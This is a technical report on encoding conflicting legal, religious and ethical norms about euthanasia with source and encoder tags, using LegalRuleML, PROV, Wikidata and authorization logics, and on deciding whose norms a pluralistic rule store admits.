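The fragment below encodes the part of N1 that covers a patient with a written declaration, where the translated act uses the word "may". It relies on entries elsewhere in the file for the act, the legislature, the country and encoder A. The prefix `ex` marks invented identifiers.

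```xml
<lrml:Roles>
  <lrml:Role key="role1" iri="ex:author">
    <lrml:filledBy keyref="#encoderA"/>
    <lrml:forExpression keyref="#n1"/>
  </lrml:Role>
</lrml:Roles>

<lrml:Context key="n1-context">
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#act2002-art2"/>
  <lrml:appliesAuthority keyref="#dutch-legislature"/>
  <lrml:appliesJurisdiction keyref="#netherlands"/>
  <lrml:inScope keyref="#n1"/>
</lrml:Context>

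<lrml:Statements>
  <lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="n1">
    <ruleml:Rule key=":n1-rule">
      <ruleml:if>
        <ruleml:Atom>
          <ruleml:Rel iri="ex:dueCareAndDeclaration"/>
          <ruleml:Var>Doctor</ruleml:Var>
          <ruleml:Var>Patient</ruleml:Var>
        </ruleml:Atom>
      </ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:then>
        <lrml:Permission>
          <ruleml:slot>
            <lrml:Bearer/>
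            <ruleml:Var>Doctor</ruleml:Var>
          </ruleml:slot>
          <ruleml:Atom>
            <ruleml:Rel iri="ex:endLifeOnRequest"/>
            <ruleml:Var>Doctor</ruleml:Var>
            <ruleml:Var>Patient</ruleml:Var>
          </ruleml:Atom>
        </lrml:Permission>
      </ruleml:then>
    </ruleml:Rule>
  </lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
</lrml:Statements>
```

The `PrescriptiveStatement` is the formula, with a condition after `if` and a permission after `then`. Its conclusion must be an obligation, prohibition, permission or right. A `ConstitutiveStatement` is for norms about what counts as what, and its conclusion cannot be any of these four. OASIS recognises weak and strong permission, and the permission in this fragment is strong.

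For the other patients, the encoder may want to record only that the doctor goes unpunished. LegalRuleML has no operator for this, but the encoder can still express it because LegalRuleML treats penalties separately from prohibitions. The encoder stores the prohibition on ending a life on request and the penalty of up to twelve years, and connects them with a "reparation" link. A defeater then blocks the penalty for a doctor who met the criteria and reported the death. Because a defeater cannot establish anything, it does not create a permission. The act stays forbidden but is not punished, which is close to the Dutch "niet strafbaar".

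LegalRuleML stores the tags in the context, outside the formula. A program that copies only the `Statements` block into a reasoning engine therefore gives the engine the untagged permission that causes collapse. OASIS designed LegalRuleML to be independent of any particular logic, so the engine determines whether a conclusion keeps the tags of its premises.

### Rival readings of one passage

Both encodings of N1, the permission and the blocked penalty, are defensible readings of Dutch law. According to *Legal interpretation in expert systems*, most rule-based legal programs have treated each provision as having a single interpretation, though lawyers know that many have several. In LegalRuleML, by contrast, one file can hold incompatible readings of the same text, and a user can identify them and select one (Athan, Governatori and colleagues, 2014, *Legal Interpretations in LegalRuleML*).

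The `Alternatives` element records rival readings of a source, and Palmirani lists four templates for it. In the simplest, one passage yields different rules, as when article 2 of the Dutch act yields either a permission or an exemption. In the second, the readings share a passage but combine it with different ones. Encoder A might read article 2 with the Penal Code, while encoder B reads it with the act's provision on written declarations. In the third, one passage yields different sets of rules. Encoder A might turn the six criteria of due care into six rules, while encoder B writes one. In the fourth, several passages together yield rival sets of rules, which may overlap.

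OASIS illustrates the mechanism with a dispute that went to a court in Imola, Italy. A 1990 statute set a benefit at one third (80 per cent of five-twelfths) of the income "earned and reported for tax purposes" in the second year before the application. Italians at the time reported income the year after they earned it, so nobody had income earned and reported in the same year, and the rule, read literally, never applied. For an application in 1998, the freelancer who claimed the benefit took the phrase to mean income earned in 1996, while the employer took it to mean income reported in 1996, which had been earned in 1995. The judge agreed with the freelancer.

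The LegalRuleML version stores all three readings as alternatives, of which any context can select at most one. A `Context` named "adjudication" selects the freelancer's. The record therefore shows who proposed each reading and which one the court adopted. It doesn't show why the judge preferred that reading, and the software could not have chosen it for him. OASIS explicitly treats how interpretations arise as out of scope. This seems right for a storage format, since an encoder who could enter only the winning reading would have to decide the case before storing it.

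`Alternatives` would be the wrong element for N1 and N2, because its members are mutually exclusive accounts of what one source requires. N1 and N2 come from different sources, and both reports are true. Grouping them would build collapse into the file format by requiring every context to use either the Dutch legislature's rule or the Vatican's.

### Keeping a rule tied to its passage

A second encoder can only disagree with the first if both can find the passage a rule came from. Researchers in AI and law call the link between a formal rule and its source text "isomorphism". Gordon and colleagues define it strictly, as a one-to-one correspondence between rules in the model and units of text in the source. Under their definition, an encoder should not merge a general rule with exceptions that the legislature put in other sections.

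Palmirani gives an example from an EU regulation on energy networks. Article 3 requires regional groups. Article 24 exempts Cyprus and Malta, which have no connection to the European gas network. A later paragraph of article 24 ends the exemption when either country gets its connection, or on 31 December 2029 if that comes first. She encodes these as three rules, each of which overrides the one before. One long rule could give the same answers, but if the EU postponed the 2029 deadline, the encoder would have to take that rule apart instead of changing one of the three.

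Legalese takes the idea further in *Design principles*, its documentation for a legal programming language called L4. Legalese wants code to look like the legal text, in the hope that lawyers can check it without learning to program. It concedes that its design principles sometimes conflict.

OASIS links rules to passages less strictly than Gordon and colleagues do, allowing many rules for one passage and many passages for one rule. N1 has to be linked to more than one passage because its exemption draws on two statutes. *Legal interpretation in expert systems* finds a conflict between isomorphism and multiple readings, since a one-to-one correspondence allows only one rule per provision. It proposes to keep both by adding a layer of knowledge about the rules. The looser link in LegalRuleML avoids the conflict, but a reader who starts from article 2 may find several rules and have to work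 out how they relate.

Some rules have no source passage. Palmirani, Cervone and colleagues name three cases in *RAWE*, which describes an editing program for LegalRuleML. Some rules are implicit in the legal system, such as the principle that a later law prevails over an earlier one. Others are the encoder's own summary of expert knowledge, and a reasoning engine produces the rest. An empty passage field could mean any of these, so the encoder should record which one applies. If an engine concludes that a Dutch doctor may end the life of a particular patient, giving only "Dutch legislature" as the source would be misleading, because parliament made no decision about that patient.

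The link also has to specify a version. Akoma Ntoso, an XML standard for legislative documents, does this by combining the country, the document's type, date and number, the language, the version and the article in one identifier. Palmirani's example is article 48, paragraph 3, of a 2006 EU directive. The original text required a committee to adopt rules of procedure. In 2008 the EU replaced it, under the same paragraph number, with a duty on the European Commission to review its own powers and report to the European Parliament. A link to "article 48(3)" without a date would attach the committee's duty to the text about the Commission.

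In the RAWE editor, an encoder selects a passage of Akoma Ntoso text with the mouse, and the program copies the passage's metadata, such as dates, into the context of the new rule. This saves typing and keeps the dates consistent when a statute has been amended several times. The version that Palmirani and colleagues describe could not yet store multiple interpretations of one fragment, although the format could.

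Other projects attach source data at different points. Calculemus-FLINT, a Dutch method that Robert van Doesburg and Tom van Engers developed, breaks legislation into frames for acts, facts and duties. An act frame has slots for the actor, recipient, preconditions and effects, along with references to the passages that justify the interpretation. For N1, the actor would be the doctor, the recipient the patient, and the preconditions the criteria of due care. The references are part of the act frame, so anyone who looks up the act also sees its legal basis.

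Livio Robaldo and Xin Sun's reified input/output logic keeps a norm's source outside the formula. In input/output logic, a norm is a pair $(a, b)$, where $a$ is a condition and $b$ is what the norm requires when the condition holds. The pair has no truth value, like von Wright's prescriptions, and no place to record an issuer. "Reified" means that each event gets its own name, so a formula can refer to the doctor's report of a death as well as to the death. When Robaldo and colleagues encoded the EU's data protection regulation in this logic, they stored the formulas in LegalRuleML and linked them to an Akoma Ntoso version of the text. This markup records the provenance, which is lost if the formulas are copied without it.

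### Source and encoder

OASIS points out that only the legal text is binding. A formal rule is somebody's rendering of that text, so a record should distinguish the body that made the norm from the person who wrote the formula. LegalRuleML mostly does this, but `Authority` is ambiguous. OASIS defines it as a person or organisation with the power to create, endorse or enforce legal norms, which suggests the Dutch legislature for N1. But in the same passage, OASIS introduces `Authority` as a mark of the authenticity of "the provenance of the formal model", and it later describes the element that applies `Authority` as a way of "assigning the authority of the editor of the rule". On that reading, the authority for N1 is encoder A, or whoever vouches for encoder A.

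The field's definition also allows several bodies to count as the authority. Parliament created N1, prosecutors enforce the Penal Code, and a ministry might one day endorse an official formal version. These bodies could disagree about what N1 requires.

`Agent` has a similar problem. OASIS says the agent is usually the author of the rule model, but its examples of functions are political. One lists Tara Athan, an editor of the standard, as a senator. Another describes a search for all the rules "modelled by President Obama" as chief executive. Obama issued executive orders, but someone else presumably encoded them in XML. Encoders can avoid this confusion by following the example file in *RAWE*, which lists Palmirani as the author of a formal rule and the US Congress as the authority.

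If a rule's only tag names its source, the encoder's mistakes are attributed to that source. One of OASIS's own examples shows how easily this happens. Under section 29 of an Australian consumer credit act, the criminal penalty for offering credit without a licence is 200 penalty units, two years in prison, or both. OASIS encodes these as a "suborder list", in which each item takes effect only after a violation of all the items before it. Read literally, this encoding means that the offender owes 200 penalty units, goes to prison only if he fails to pay, and faces the combined penalty only if he also escapes prison. The statute joins the three options with a plain "or", but a record tagged only "Australian Parliament" would attribute OASIS's ordering to the Parliament.

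Encoders can also get dates wrong. *RAWE* gives 9 December 1999 as the date when the US Code's $750 minimum award for copyright infringement takes effect, while the OASIS standard gives 1 February 2001. Palmirani worked on both documents. The encodings are illustrations for programmers, so the error does little harm there, but it would matter in a store that people consulted. If the store had only source tags, Congress would appear to have set two dates. With encoder tags, a checker can see that two encodings differ and check the statute.

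Encoder tags, which record who encoded each rule, help distinguish encoding mistakes from contradictions in the source. In the running case, an encoder misread paragraphs 2277 and 2279 of the Catechism and made the Vatican appear to contradict itself, while a town council really did have two incompatible bylaws. The source tags look the same in both cases. If a second encoder's version of the Catechism has no contradiction, the first encoder is more likely to be at fault. If everyone who encodes the bylaws finds the contradiction, it is probably in the bylaws themselves. Once someone finds a mistake, a checker can also use the encoder tag to find every other rule by the same person. Programs that extract rules automatically need an encoder tag for the same reason.

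When a parliament publishes its own formal version of a law, the two tags contain the same name, and keeping them apart costs nothing.

There is only a little evidence on how often encoders disagree. In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had legally trained participants turn the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into code. Checks for technical consistency made the participants' rules significantly more similar, but problems of interpretation remained, including ambiguous syntax and references to other parts of the law, and these required legal judgement. Some disagreement between encoders is therefore about the law, and some is about style, which better tools can remove.

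Encoding may be less reliable for political texts. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) had trained coders sort the statements in sample manifestos into policy categories. They concluded that misclassification was a serious and systematic problem in the main dataset of this kind. Choosing a category is arguably easier than writing a formal rule, so encoders of N4 have little reason to be confident in their work.

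### PROV and Wikidata

General-purpose provenance tools can be clearer than LegalRuleML about who did what. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a vocabulary for describing where any kind of data comes from. It has entities (such as documents), activities that use or produce them, and agents who bear responsibility. In PROV, the text of the 2002 act is one entity, which the encoder attributes to the Dutch legislature. The formal rule is another entity, derived from the first. An encoding activity used the text and produced the rule, and encoder A is the agent for that activity. Because the legislature is attached to the text and encoder A to the encoding activity, their roles stay distinct. The English translation can be recorded as a third entity between the act and the rule, with its own author. This is useful because the word "may" in the fragment above is the translator's.

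PROV has no vocabulary for legal force, jurisdiction, modality or the difference between a bill and a law. It attributes a statute to a legislature the same way it attributes a photograph to a photographer. A rule store would therefore need PROV for the history of a record and something like LegalRuleML for its legal content.

Wikidata, the knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, was designed to accommodate conflicting claims. Each statement has a property and a value, and editors can add qualifiers (such as a period of validity) and references to sources. Two contradictory statements can appear on the same page, each with its own reference. Editors also rank each statement as preferred, normal or deprecated.

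Ranks can hide a disagreement that the references record. The usual short form of a Wikidata query returns only the best-ranked statements for a property. Suppose a Wikidata-style store had an entry on euthanasia with N1 and N2 as rival values for "moral or legal status", and an editor marked N1 as preferred. The store would keep N2 and its reference to the Catechism, but someone who ran the ordinary query would see only the Dutch exemption, and would not see who had ranked it first. Editors may give a reason for the rank but do not have to. A tagged store that ranks its norms should at least record who set the rank, since a rank can work as a priority rule.

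### Sources that never enacted anything

The Vatican and the WMA are among the easiest non-legal sources to record, but they fit awkwardly into LegalRuleML. Both are identifiable organisations that publish official texts, one of them in numbered paragraphs. However, OASIS defines a legal norm as a binding directive from a legal authority, which rules out N4 and probably N3. LegalRuleML has a separate element for sources that are not legal texts, but it usually points to other files of formal rules. An encoder can stretch the definitions, since LegalRuleML lets users point to their own vocabularies, and add "church" as a type of authority and "proposed" as a status.

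Stretching does not help with "utilitarianism permits voluntary euthanasia", because nobody issued that norm. Utilitarians hold, roughly, that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone affected, and they have no assembly that could adopt a position. The date and status fields would be empty, because no act brought the norm into force and none could repeal it, and there is no fixed text to link to. Peter Singer has defended voluntary euthanasia on largely utilitarian grounds, but another utilitarian might oppose legalising it because of its effects on trust in doctors.

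The practical solution is to tag the norm with a particular author and work, such as Singer's *Practical Ethics*, and to store "Singer is a utilitarian" as a separate claim with its own source. That claim is uncontroversial, but similar claims about Kantians are disputed. Kant condemned suicide, while some philosophers who call themselves Kantians defend assisted dying on grounds of autonomy, and whether they count as Kantians is part of the dispute. If membership is recorded separately, the store can hold both one author's claim that these philosophers are Kantians and someone else's denial. An encoder who writes "Kantian ethics" in the source tag takes a side in a dispute that should only have been recorded.

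Political texts are plentiful, but it is hard to decide whose views they represent. Podt's bill is evidence of what Podt proposes. The claim "D66 supports N4" also needs a manifesto or a vote to support it, because members of a party can differ on questions like this one. The claim "Liberals support N4" is weaker still, because the VVD is also a liberal party and its members had questions about the bill.

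Narrow tags of this kind are accurate, but they often cover less than the user asked about. Someone who wants to know the Protestant position on euthanasia gets a list of statements by particular churches, and no office can decide which churches count or which statement represents the rest. An encoder who wants a single record under "Protestant teaching" has to choose among them, and that choice largely determines what the record contains.

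## Deciding whose rules are admitted

The store in the running case holds records from a parliament, the Vatican, a doctors' federation and a Dutch politician. It has nothing from patients, nurses, Muslims or Protestants, and none of the ten fields gives a reason for their absence. A source tag shows who issued a norm that is already in the store, but not whether the norm belongs there.

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates three easily confused decisions. Standing is whose ethical views count. Measurement is how to find out what those views are, such as by a vote, a survey or observation of how people behave. Aggregation is how to combine the views into one. Baum writes about AI systems that act on the views of society as a whole, which require all three decisions. The designers of a store of tagged norms can postpone aggregation until somebody has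 to act, but they cannot postpone standing or measurement.

Baum argues that designers must make these decisions at the start and can't leave them to the process itself. A vote on who should have standing needs voters, and someone has to pick them. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. The same problem arises for a store whose contributors vote on new sources, and for the Jiminy advisor, a proposed program that consults the norms of several stakeholders. If a designer builds in his own ethical view, Baum counts him as the only person with standing. Whoever picked N1 to N4 was in much the same position, and no tag shows who it was. An eleventh field, recording who admitted the source and on what grounds, would at least let users know whose decision to challenge.

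### Everyone affected, or recognised authorities

One option is to admit everyone whom the norms affect. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) examines the case for this. Reasonable people disagree about which rules are right, and about whether there is a correct answer, so we can't justify a machine's rules by showing that they are correct. Defenders of the democratic approach hope to justify the rules politically instead, as legitimate because everyone affected had a say in them.

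For euthanasia, the people affected include patients, relatives, doctors and nurses, and perhaps disabled people who fear pressure to ask for it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts even people whom an AI system affects only indirectly as stakeholders. Seth Baum lists groups that are hard cases for any such rule, including children, future generations and animals. Children matter here because the Dutch act covers patients as young as twelve, who cannot vote. A patient with advanced dementia is affected more directly than anyone but cannot answer a questionnaire. For beings who can't speak for themselves, Baum suggests a proxy who describes the views they would have. The written declaration in the Dutch act is a little like this, with the patient's earlier self as the proxy.

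Most of the people affected have opinions about euthanasia but have never issued a rule, so the store would have nothing of theirs to record. Some procedure has to turn their opinions into a norm. Parliamentary lawmaking is one, and a defender of the rule could say that N1 already represents Dutch adults. AI companies have tried others. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both began public deliberation about values, but that neither has fully built the results into its models.

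Admitting only recognised authorities is much easier because they publish dated official texts, so an encoder can fill in most of the fields. N1, N2 and N3 would probably be admitted. N4 would not be if "authority" means the power to issue the norm, since Podt can only propose it.

Admitting only rules from recognised authorities favours traditions that have a central authority. *Religie en euthanasie* (2026), from the Dutch right-to-die association NVVE, describes Catholicism and Islam as having a central teaching, and Protestantism, Buddhism and Hinduism as having none. The description fits Islam poorly, since Sunni Muslims have no equivalent of the pope. NVVE finds Buddhists and Hindus mostly opposed to euthanasia, though some thinkers in both religions would defend it in exceptional cases out of compassion. An encoder who follows this rule might store neither view.

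The anthropologist Webb Keane argues in The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026) that treating religion as a rule book is a habit that comes from scriptural religions, which in practice means the Abrahamic ones. A faith that people live mainly through ritual and relationships would give an encoder few rules to store, so admitting it as a source would do little to represent it. In the same article, the religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa adds that Buddhists and Hindus did not regard their practices as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. If she is right, the tag "Hinduism" reflects a European decision about where one source ends and the next begins.

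Companies often admit people by invitation. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, describes meetings with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, around 15 religious thinkers, invited in different ways, attended one such meeting in March 2026. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic does not list the traditions it consulted, so an outsider can't tell which ones are missing. The keeper of a norm store could avoid this problem by publishing both the sources it admitted and those it rejected.

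### Any source above a moral minimum

The remaining rule admits any source whose norms meet a minimum moral standard. Yaacov (2025) gives a detailed version in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, and first criticizes earlier programs that combine several ethical theories. Yaacov argues that these programs end up "applying one moral perspective per decision", because a ranking or some higher criterion selects the theory that governs each case.

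Yaacov gives the example of a care robot whose patient, Mr Johnson, has severe cognitive impairment and is physically resisting essential treatment. A consequentialist would sedate him at once to prevent harm. A deontologist, who puts duties before outcomes, would hesitate to override his autonomy, and a virtue ethicist would urge empathy. Yaacov wants the robot to combine light sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance, which a program that follows only one theory would miss.

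Yaacov describes what this report calls collapse at the moment of decision. The program stores every theory and discards all but one when it acts. A program that logged the theories it overruled would avoid that loss, though it would still not find the compromise. Attribution is also a problem for Yaacov's solution, because none of the three theories alone recommends the robot's response. A tagged version would have to record which source contributed which part.

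His framework has two levels. At the universal level, a "moral threshold" excludes arbitrary decisions, indefensible outcomes and norms that nobody can justify beyond their local origins. A language model would learn this threshold from philosophical writing on ethics that rejects relativism and from cases in which a respectable principle goes wrong, such as the utilitarian argument for killing one person and using the organs to save five. The model would then have to recognise new cases with the same structure.

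The local level admits values from cultural traditions, religious texts and professional codes, provided they stay within the threshold. Stakeholders can state which values should have priority, and the model learns how much weight a community gives each value in different contexts. A country may rank merit above equality, but it may not adopt a preference for discriminating against religious minorities or the view that undocumented immigrants have no basic rights.

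Yaacov calls this a conceptual blueprint and has not implemented or tested it, so there is no evidence yet that a model could learn such a threshold or apply it consistently. He also leaves open whether experts, laypeople or both should supply the judgements that guide the local level, so the problem of standing recurs there.

N1 and N2 would presumably both pass the threshold, since serious arguments support each. But the principle behind N2, the Catechism's universal ban on killing the innocent, might not. Yaacov holds that refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million lies outside the bounds of morality, even though deontology supports the refusal. The Vatican's principle seems to require that refusal, at least when the one death is the means of saving the million. So the Vatican's conclusion about euthanasia might pass the threshold while its reason fails.

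A Catholic could fairly complain that Yaacov has imposed his morality on hers. He replies that the boundaries are not arbitrary and that relativists, who have none, cannot reject oppressive norms from other cultures. That is a good reason to want a threshold, but it doesn't show that his is in the right place. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that values general enough for all of humanity, such as justice or welfare, are too coarse to guide an AI system. Everybody might accept a threshold built from these values, but it would probably exclude very little.

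Another reply is that every admission rule has moral content. Designers who admit everyone affected assume that all of those people deserve a say, and designers who admit authorities assume that authorities deserve deference. Seth Baum concludes that consulting society can reduce how much designers impose their own views but can't eliminate it.

The complaint is weaker if the threshold limits which norms a program acts on, not which ones are stored. Recording a law that persecutes a minority doesn't endorse it, and a lawyer preparing an asylum claim may need that record. The store could keep the law and add a second record, "inadmissible according to Yaacov's threshold", with its own source tag, so that the user can see whose moral view it is. But if a program refuses to act on whatever the threshold excludes, Yaacov's view still prevails over the others. Steingrüber and Baum note that the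 charge of illegitimate coercion depends on whether a system's built-in rules can coerce its users. A store that only answers questions can hardly do so, but a program that controls a hospital's drug cabinet might. The two also expect neither experts nor the public to be sufficient alone, and mention arrangements in which the public supplies reasons and experts add missing ones or veto some.

### One line each

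N1 and N2 each take up one line of the store, so a reader might think the Netherlands is evenly divided on euthanasia. Statistics Netherlands' *Vast majority do not fundamentally reject euthanasia* reports that in 2018, 87% of Dutch adults would have allowed it in some circumstances and 8% in none. A loose admission rule would make the problem worse, since a sect with a dozen members would get the same kind of tag as the Vatican.

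A tag reports what a source requires, not how many people agree with it, but readers may still infer how much support a norm has. A field for support would discourage this, provided it names the population, the date and the method. The level of support should not affect whether a norm is in the store, because a minority can be right. Recording support also doesn't require averaging people's views. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral view. An average of Dutch opinion would leave almost no trace of N2. Anthropic instead wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". One can describe two views with equal care and still report that one has ten times as many supporters.

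Support is hard to measure, though. Statistics Netherlands' *Limburg is the only province where most people still identify as religious* (2026) reports that 16% of people aged fifteen and over identified as Roman Catholic in 2025. Entering 16% as the Dutch support for N2 would be a mistake, because in the 2018 survey 91.3% of Roman Catholics would have allowed euthanasia in some circumstances, and only 3.3% would never have allowed it. A "Catholic" tag would therefore have opposite contents depending on whether the rule came from the Catechism or the survey.

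The 91.3% also needs care, because it includes people who would allow euthanasia only as a single exception, such as for a dying patient in agony. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Opinions on euthanasia*, the opening question was whether respondents were against euthanasia, and the possible answers included "yes, in all circumstances" and "no, not in all circumstances". Support among all adults fell to about 80% for patients with advanced dementia who had asked beforehand, and to 55% for people who are tired of life but physically healthy. Only the 55% bears on N4, and it measures support for euthanasia for that group in general, not for Podt's counsellors.

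Seth Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A program that watched her drive would record a preference for speed, while a questionnaire would record a preference for saving energy, and either could be taken as her true view. Dutch Catholics pose a similar problem, with their church's doctrine as a third candidate. An encoder can avoid choosing among these by storing the Catechism under "Vatican" and the survey under "Dutch Roman Catholics, 2018", as a report of opinion, since its respondents did not issue a norm.

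### How finely to divide a tradition

Even with the same texts, the encoder can change the impression the store gives by drawing the boundaries between sources differently. The table shows this for case *a*, the Dutch doctor who has met the criteria. The bishops' conferences are hypothetical, and each repeats paragraph 2277 of the Catechism.

| Sources in the store | What a reader sees on case *a* |
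|---|---|
| Dutch law, Vatican, WMA | one exempts, two oppose |
| Dutch law, Vatican, ten bishops' conferences, WMA | one exempts, twelve oppose |
| Dutch law, "Christianity", WMA | one exempts, one opposes, and one depends on which church the encoder followed |
| Dutch law, "Catholics" (from the survey), WMA | two appear to allow it, one opposes |

Everyone's views are the same in every row. Seth Baum makes a similar point about elections, where the boundaries of voting districts can decide the winner, and about AIs with standing, which could outvote everyone else by making copies of themselves. The ten bishops' conferences are copies in this sense. Bishops who repeat the Catechism aren't judging independently, so they also add no evidence that the Vatican is right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters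 grows, but only if each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong.

Treating a church as a single source hides disagreement within it. Three churches merged in 2004 to form the Protestant Church in the Netherlands. An encoder who gives each church one record would have had three Protestant sources in 2003 and one in 2005, though the merger itself changed no pastor's view of euthanasia. NVVE describes the merged church as having both very liberal and very strict leaders. It cites a survey of 653 of the church's pastors, three quarters of whom had experience of euthanasia requests from parishioners. Nearly two thirds of those pastors respected such a request, which is not quite the same as approving of it. A single record marked "permitted" or "forbidden" would misdescribe many of the pastors.

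Splitting by denomination recovers some of this detail. In the 2018 survey, 14.5% of the Dutch Reformed would never have allowed euthanasia, over four times the Catholic share, although the Catholic Church has the stricter official teaching. DutchNews.nl's *Strong support for euthanasia, majority back help for people 'tired of life'* (2019) reports that Muslims and strict Protestants were the least likely to support it. The tag "Protestant" alone would not distinguish strict Protestants from the rest.

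Narrow tags are safer for storage, because a user can group records later but can't separate sources that were stored as one. In a display or a count, the greater danger is that copies of one norm appear as separate norms. A reasonable test for giving two bodies separate lines is whether they could issue different norms on the question. Two independent Protestant churches could, so each gets its own line. A bishops' conference can't depart from the Vatican's ban, so its record can carry a link labelled "repeats N2", and the program can show both as one line. The test needs policing, because a campaign group could found five nominally independent associations to get more lines. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum warns that interested parties can manipulate standing and measurement as well as aggregation, and that it takes ethical judgement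 to tell which manipulations are bad. That judgement is needed here because people may also found an association to give an overlooked group a voice, and the two cases look much the same from the outside.

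## Reasoning from conflicting rules without mixing their sources

After someone has decided which sources to admit, a program that draws conclusions from their norms can still lose track of a source at any step. Storing N2 as $O_{C}(\neg a)$ keeps its source on record only if every rule of inference preserves the subscript.

### One operator per source

Two conflicting duties are a harder test than N1 and N2, so let H be the hospital that orders its doctors to carry out every request meeting the Dutch criteria. Its order is $O_{H}(a)$, and the Vatican's ban is $O_{C}(\neg a)$. Describing one situation in which both are true is enough to prove them consistent.

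Logicians usually read $O_x(p)$ as "p holds in every possible world that is ideal by x's standards". Suppose a request has just reached the doctor in world w. In world u he carries it out, and in world v he declines. Seen from w, the hospital's only ideal world is u and the Vatican's only ideal world is v. Since $a$ is true in u, $O_{H}(a)$ is true in w. Since $a$ is false in v, $O_{C}(\neg a)$ is true in w as well. Axiom D, which rules out contradictory duties, holds for each operator as long as each source always has at least one ideal world. (To complete the model, let u and v each be ideal as seen from themselves, for both sources.)

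So no proof can reach a contradiction from the two formulas. Axiom K combines only duties under the same operator, so a program can't derive $O_{H}(a \wedge \neg a)$ from them. The program can still find the conflict by searching for pairs in which one source requires a sentence and another requires its negation. This search works only if $a$ stands for the same act in both sources, and the encoder must ensure this.

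Checking such formulas for consistency takes a lot of computation in the worst case, but most of it is needed even with a single source. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that a program can solve it with a modest amount of memory but may need exponential time. It remains PSPACE-complete however many operators the encoder adds.

### "Says" and non-interference

Subscripts alone give no way to record that a bishops' conference repeats the Vatican, or that encoder A is reporting what the Vatican teaches. Computer scientists had similar needs when they designed systems that decide whose requests to grant. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic of "principals", which are people, machines or anything else that can make a statement. Its basic formula is "A says s", and three of its rules matter here:

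$$A \text{ says } (s \to t) \;\to\; (A \text{ says } s \to A \text{ says } t)$$

$$\text{if } s \text{ is a theorem, then so is } A \text{ says } s$$

$$A \text{ speaks for } B \;\to\; (A \text{ says } s \to B \text{ says } s)$$

Under the first two rules, a principal says whatever follows from its own statements, much like Åqvist's operator $N_x$. The addition is the "speaks for" link between principals. If the Vatican speaks for a bishops' conference, the conference says whatever the Vatican says. An encoder who enters the link backwards attributes every local bishop's statement to the Vatican. The link also covers all subjects, so a hospital that wanted to adopt only the WMA's policy on euthanasia would need a narrower link.

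"Says" can apply to another "says", so a formula can also record who encoded the rule. A full record of N2 reads "encoder A says that the Vatican says $O(\neg a)$". Anyone who consults the store will usually want to drop "encoder A says" and rely on the report, and a store can't work without this kind of trust in its encoders. Access-control logics write the assumption as "A controls s", which means that if A says s, then s. If encoder A controls "the Vatican says $O(\neg a)$", the program may conclude from A's record that the Vatican does say it.

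Letting the Vatican control $O(\neg a)$ is a much larger step, because the program then derives $O(\neg a)$ without a tag. If the hospital also controls $O(a)$, both duties lose their tags and contradict each other under axiom D. When two sources disagree about a question, a designer can therefore give control over it to only one of them, and that choice determines which source prevails.

Even if no source controls anything, one source's statements might affect another's conclusions. Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, prove two "non-interference" properties that rule this out. An administrator can use them to show that, under a given policy, assertions by certain principals don't affect the truth of assertions by others.

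The guarantee depends on the other premises in the policy. Garg and Pfenning also prove cut elimination, which means that every provable conclusion has a direct proof, built only from parts of the premises and the conclusion. In a direct proof in a logic of this kind, a program can use the content of the Vatican's statements only while proving something that the Vatican says. Suppose the question is whether the Dutch legislature exempts a doctor. The Vatican's statements can't affect the answer if the question doesn't mention what the Vatican says and no other premise has "the Vatican says ..." as a condition. (A premise about whatever any church says would count as such a premise, and so would a declaration that the Vatican speaks for the legislature.) If both requirements are met, the encoder could delete every Vatican record without changing what the program can prove about Dutch law.

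If a hospital's rules forbid staff to perform any procedure that the WMA opposes, the condition fails, as it should, because the hospital has chosen to let the WMA's statements count. An administrator can find every rule that does this by searching for conditions that mention the WMA. But the guarantee covers only tagged statements, so the theorem offers no protection if an encoder enters N2 as a bare $O(\neg a)$, without a source tag.

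Norms about "every doctor" or "some independent physician" need the quantifiers of first-order logic. In *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization*, Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues describe their logic as the first with both a non-interference guarantee and support for all the first-order connectives. But no program can decide every question in full first-order logic, so a practical store would have to restrict the form of its rules.

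### Conclusions that carry their premises

Source operators record who requires what, but a user who doubts an answer also needs to know which records and facts the program used to reach it. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (1986) attaches this information to every conclusion as a label. A label is a collection of "environments", each a minimal set of assumptions from which the conclusion follows.

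Take the conclusion that at least one source in the store opposes what a particular doctor did. The program has two facts: $d$, that the doctor ended a patient's life at her request to end her suffering, and $c$, that she was capable of making decisions. It also has the records $n_2$ and $n_3$, with the WMA's "opposed" read as a prohibition. The Catechism's ban applies whatever the patient's capacity, so $d$ and $n_2$ are enough. The WMA's definition requires capacity, so that route needs $c$ too. The label is

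$$\{\{d, n_2\},\ \{d, c, n_3\}\}$$

Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen worked out an algebraic version for databases in 2007, which they called provenance semirings. Multiplication joins premises that a derivation uses together, and addition separates alternative derivations. The same label becomes

$$d\,n_2 + d\,c\,n_3$$

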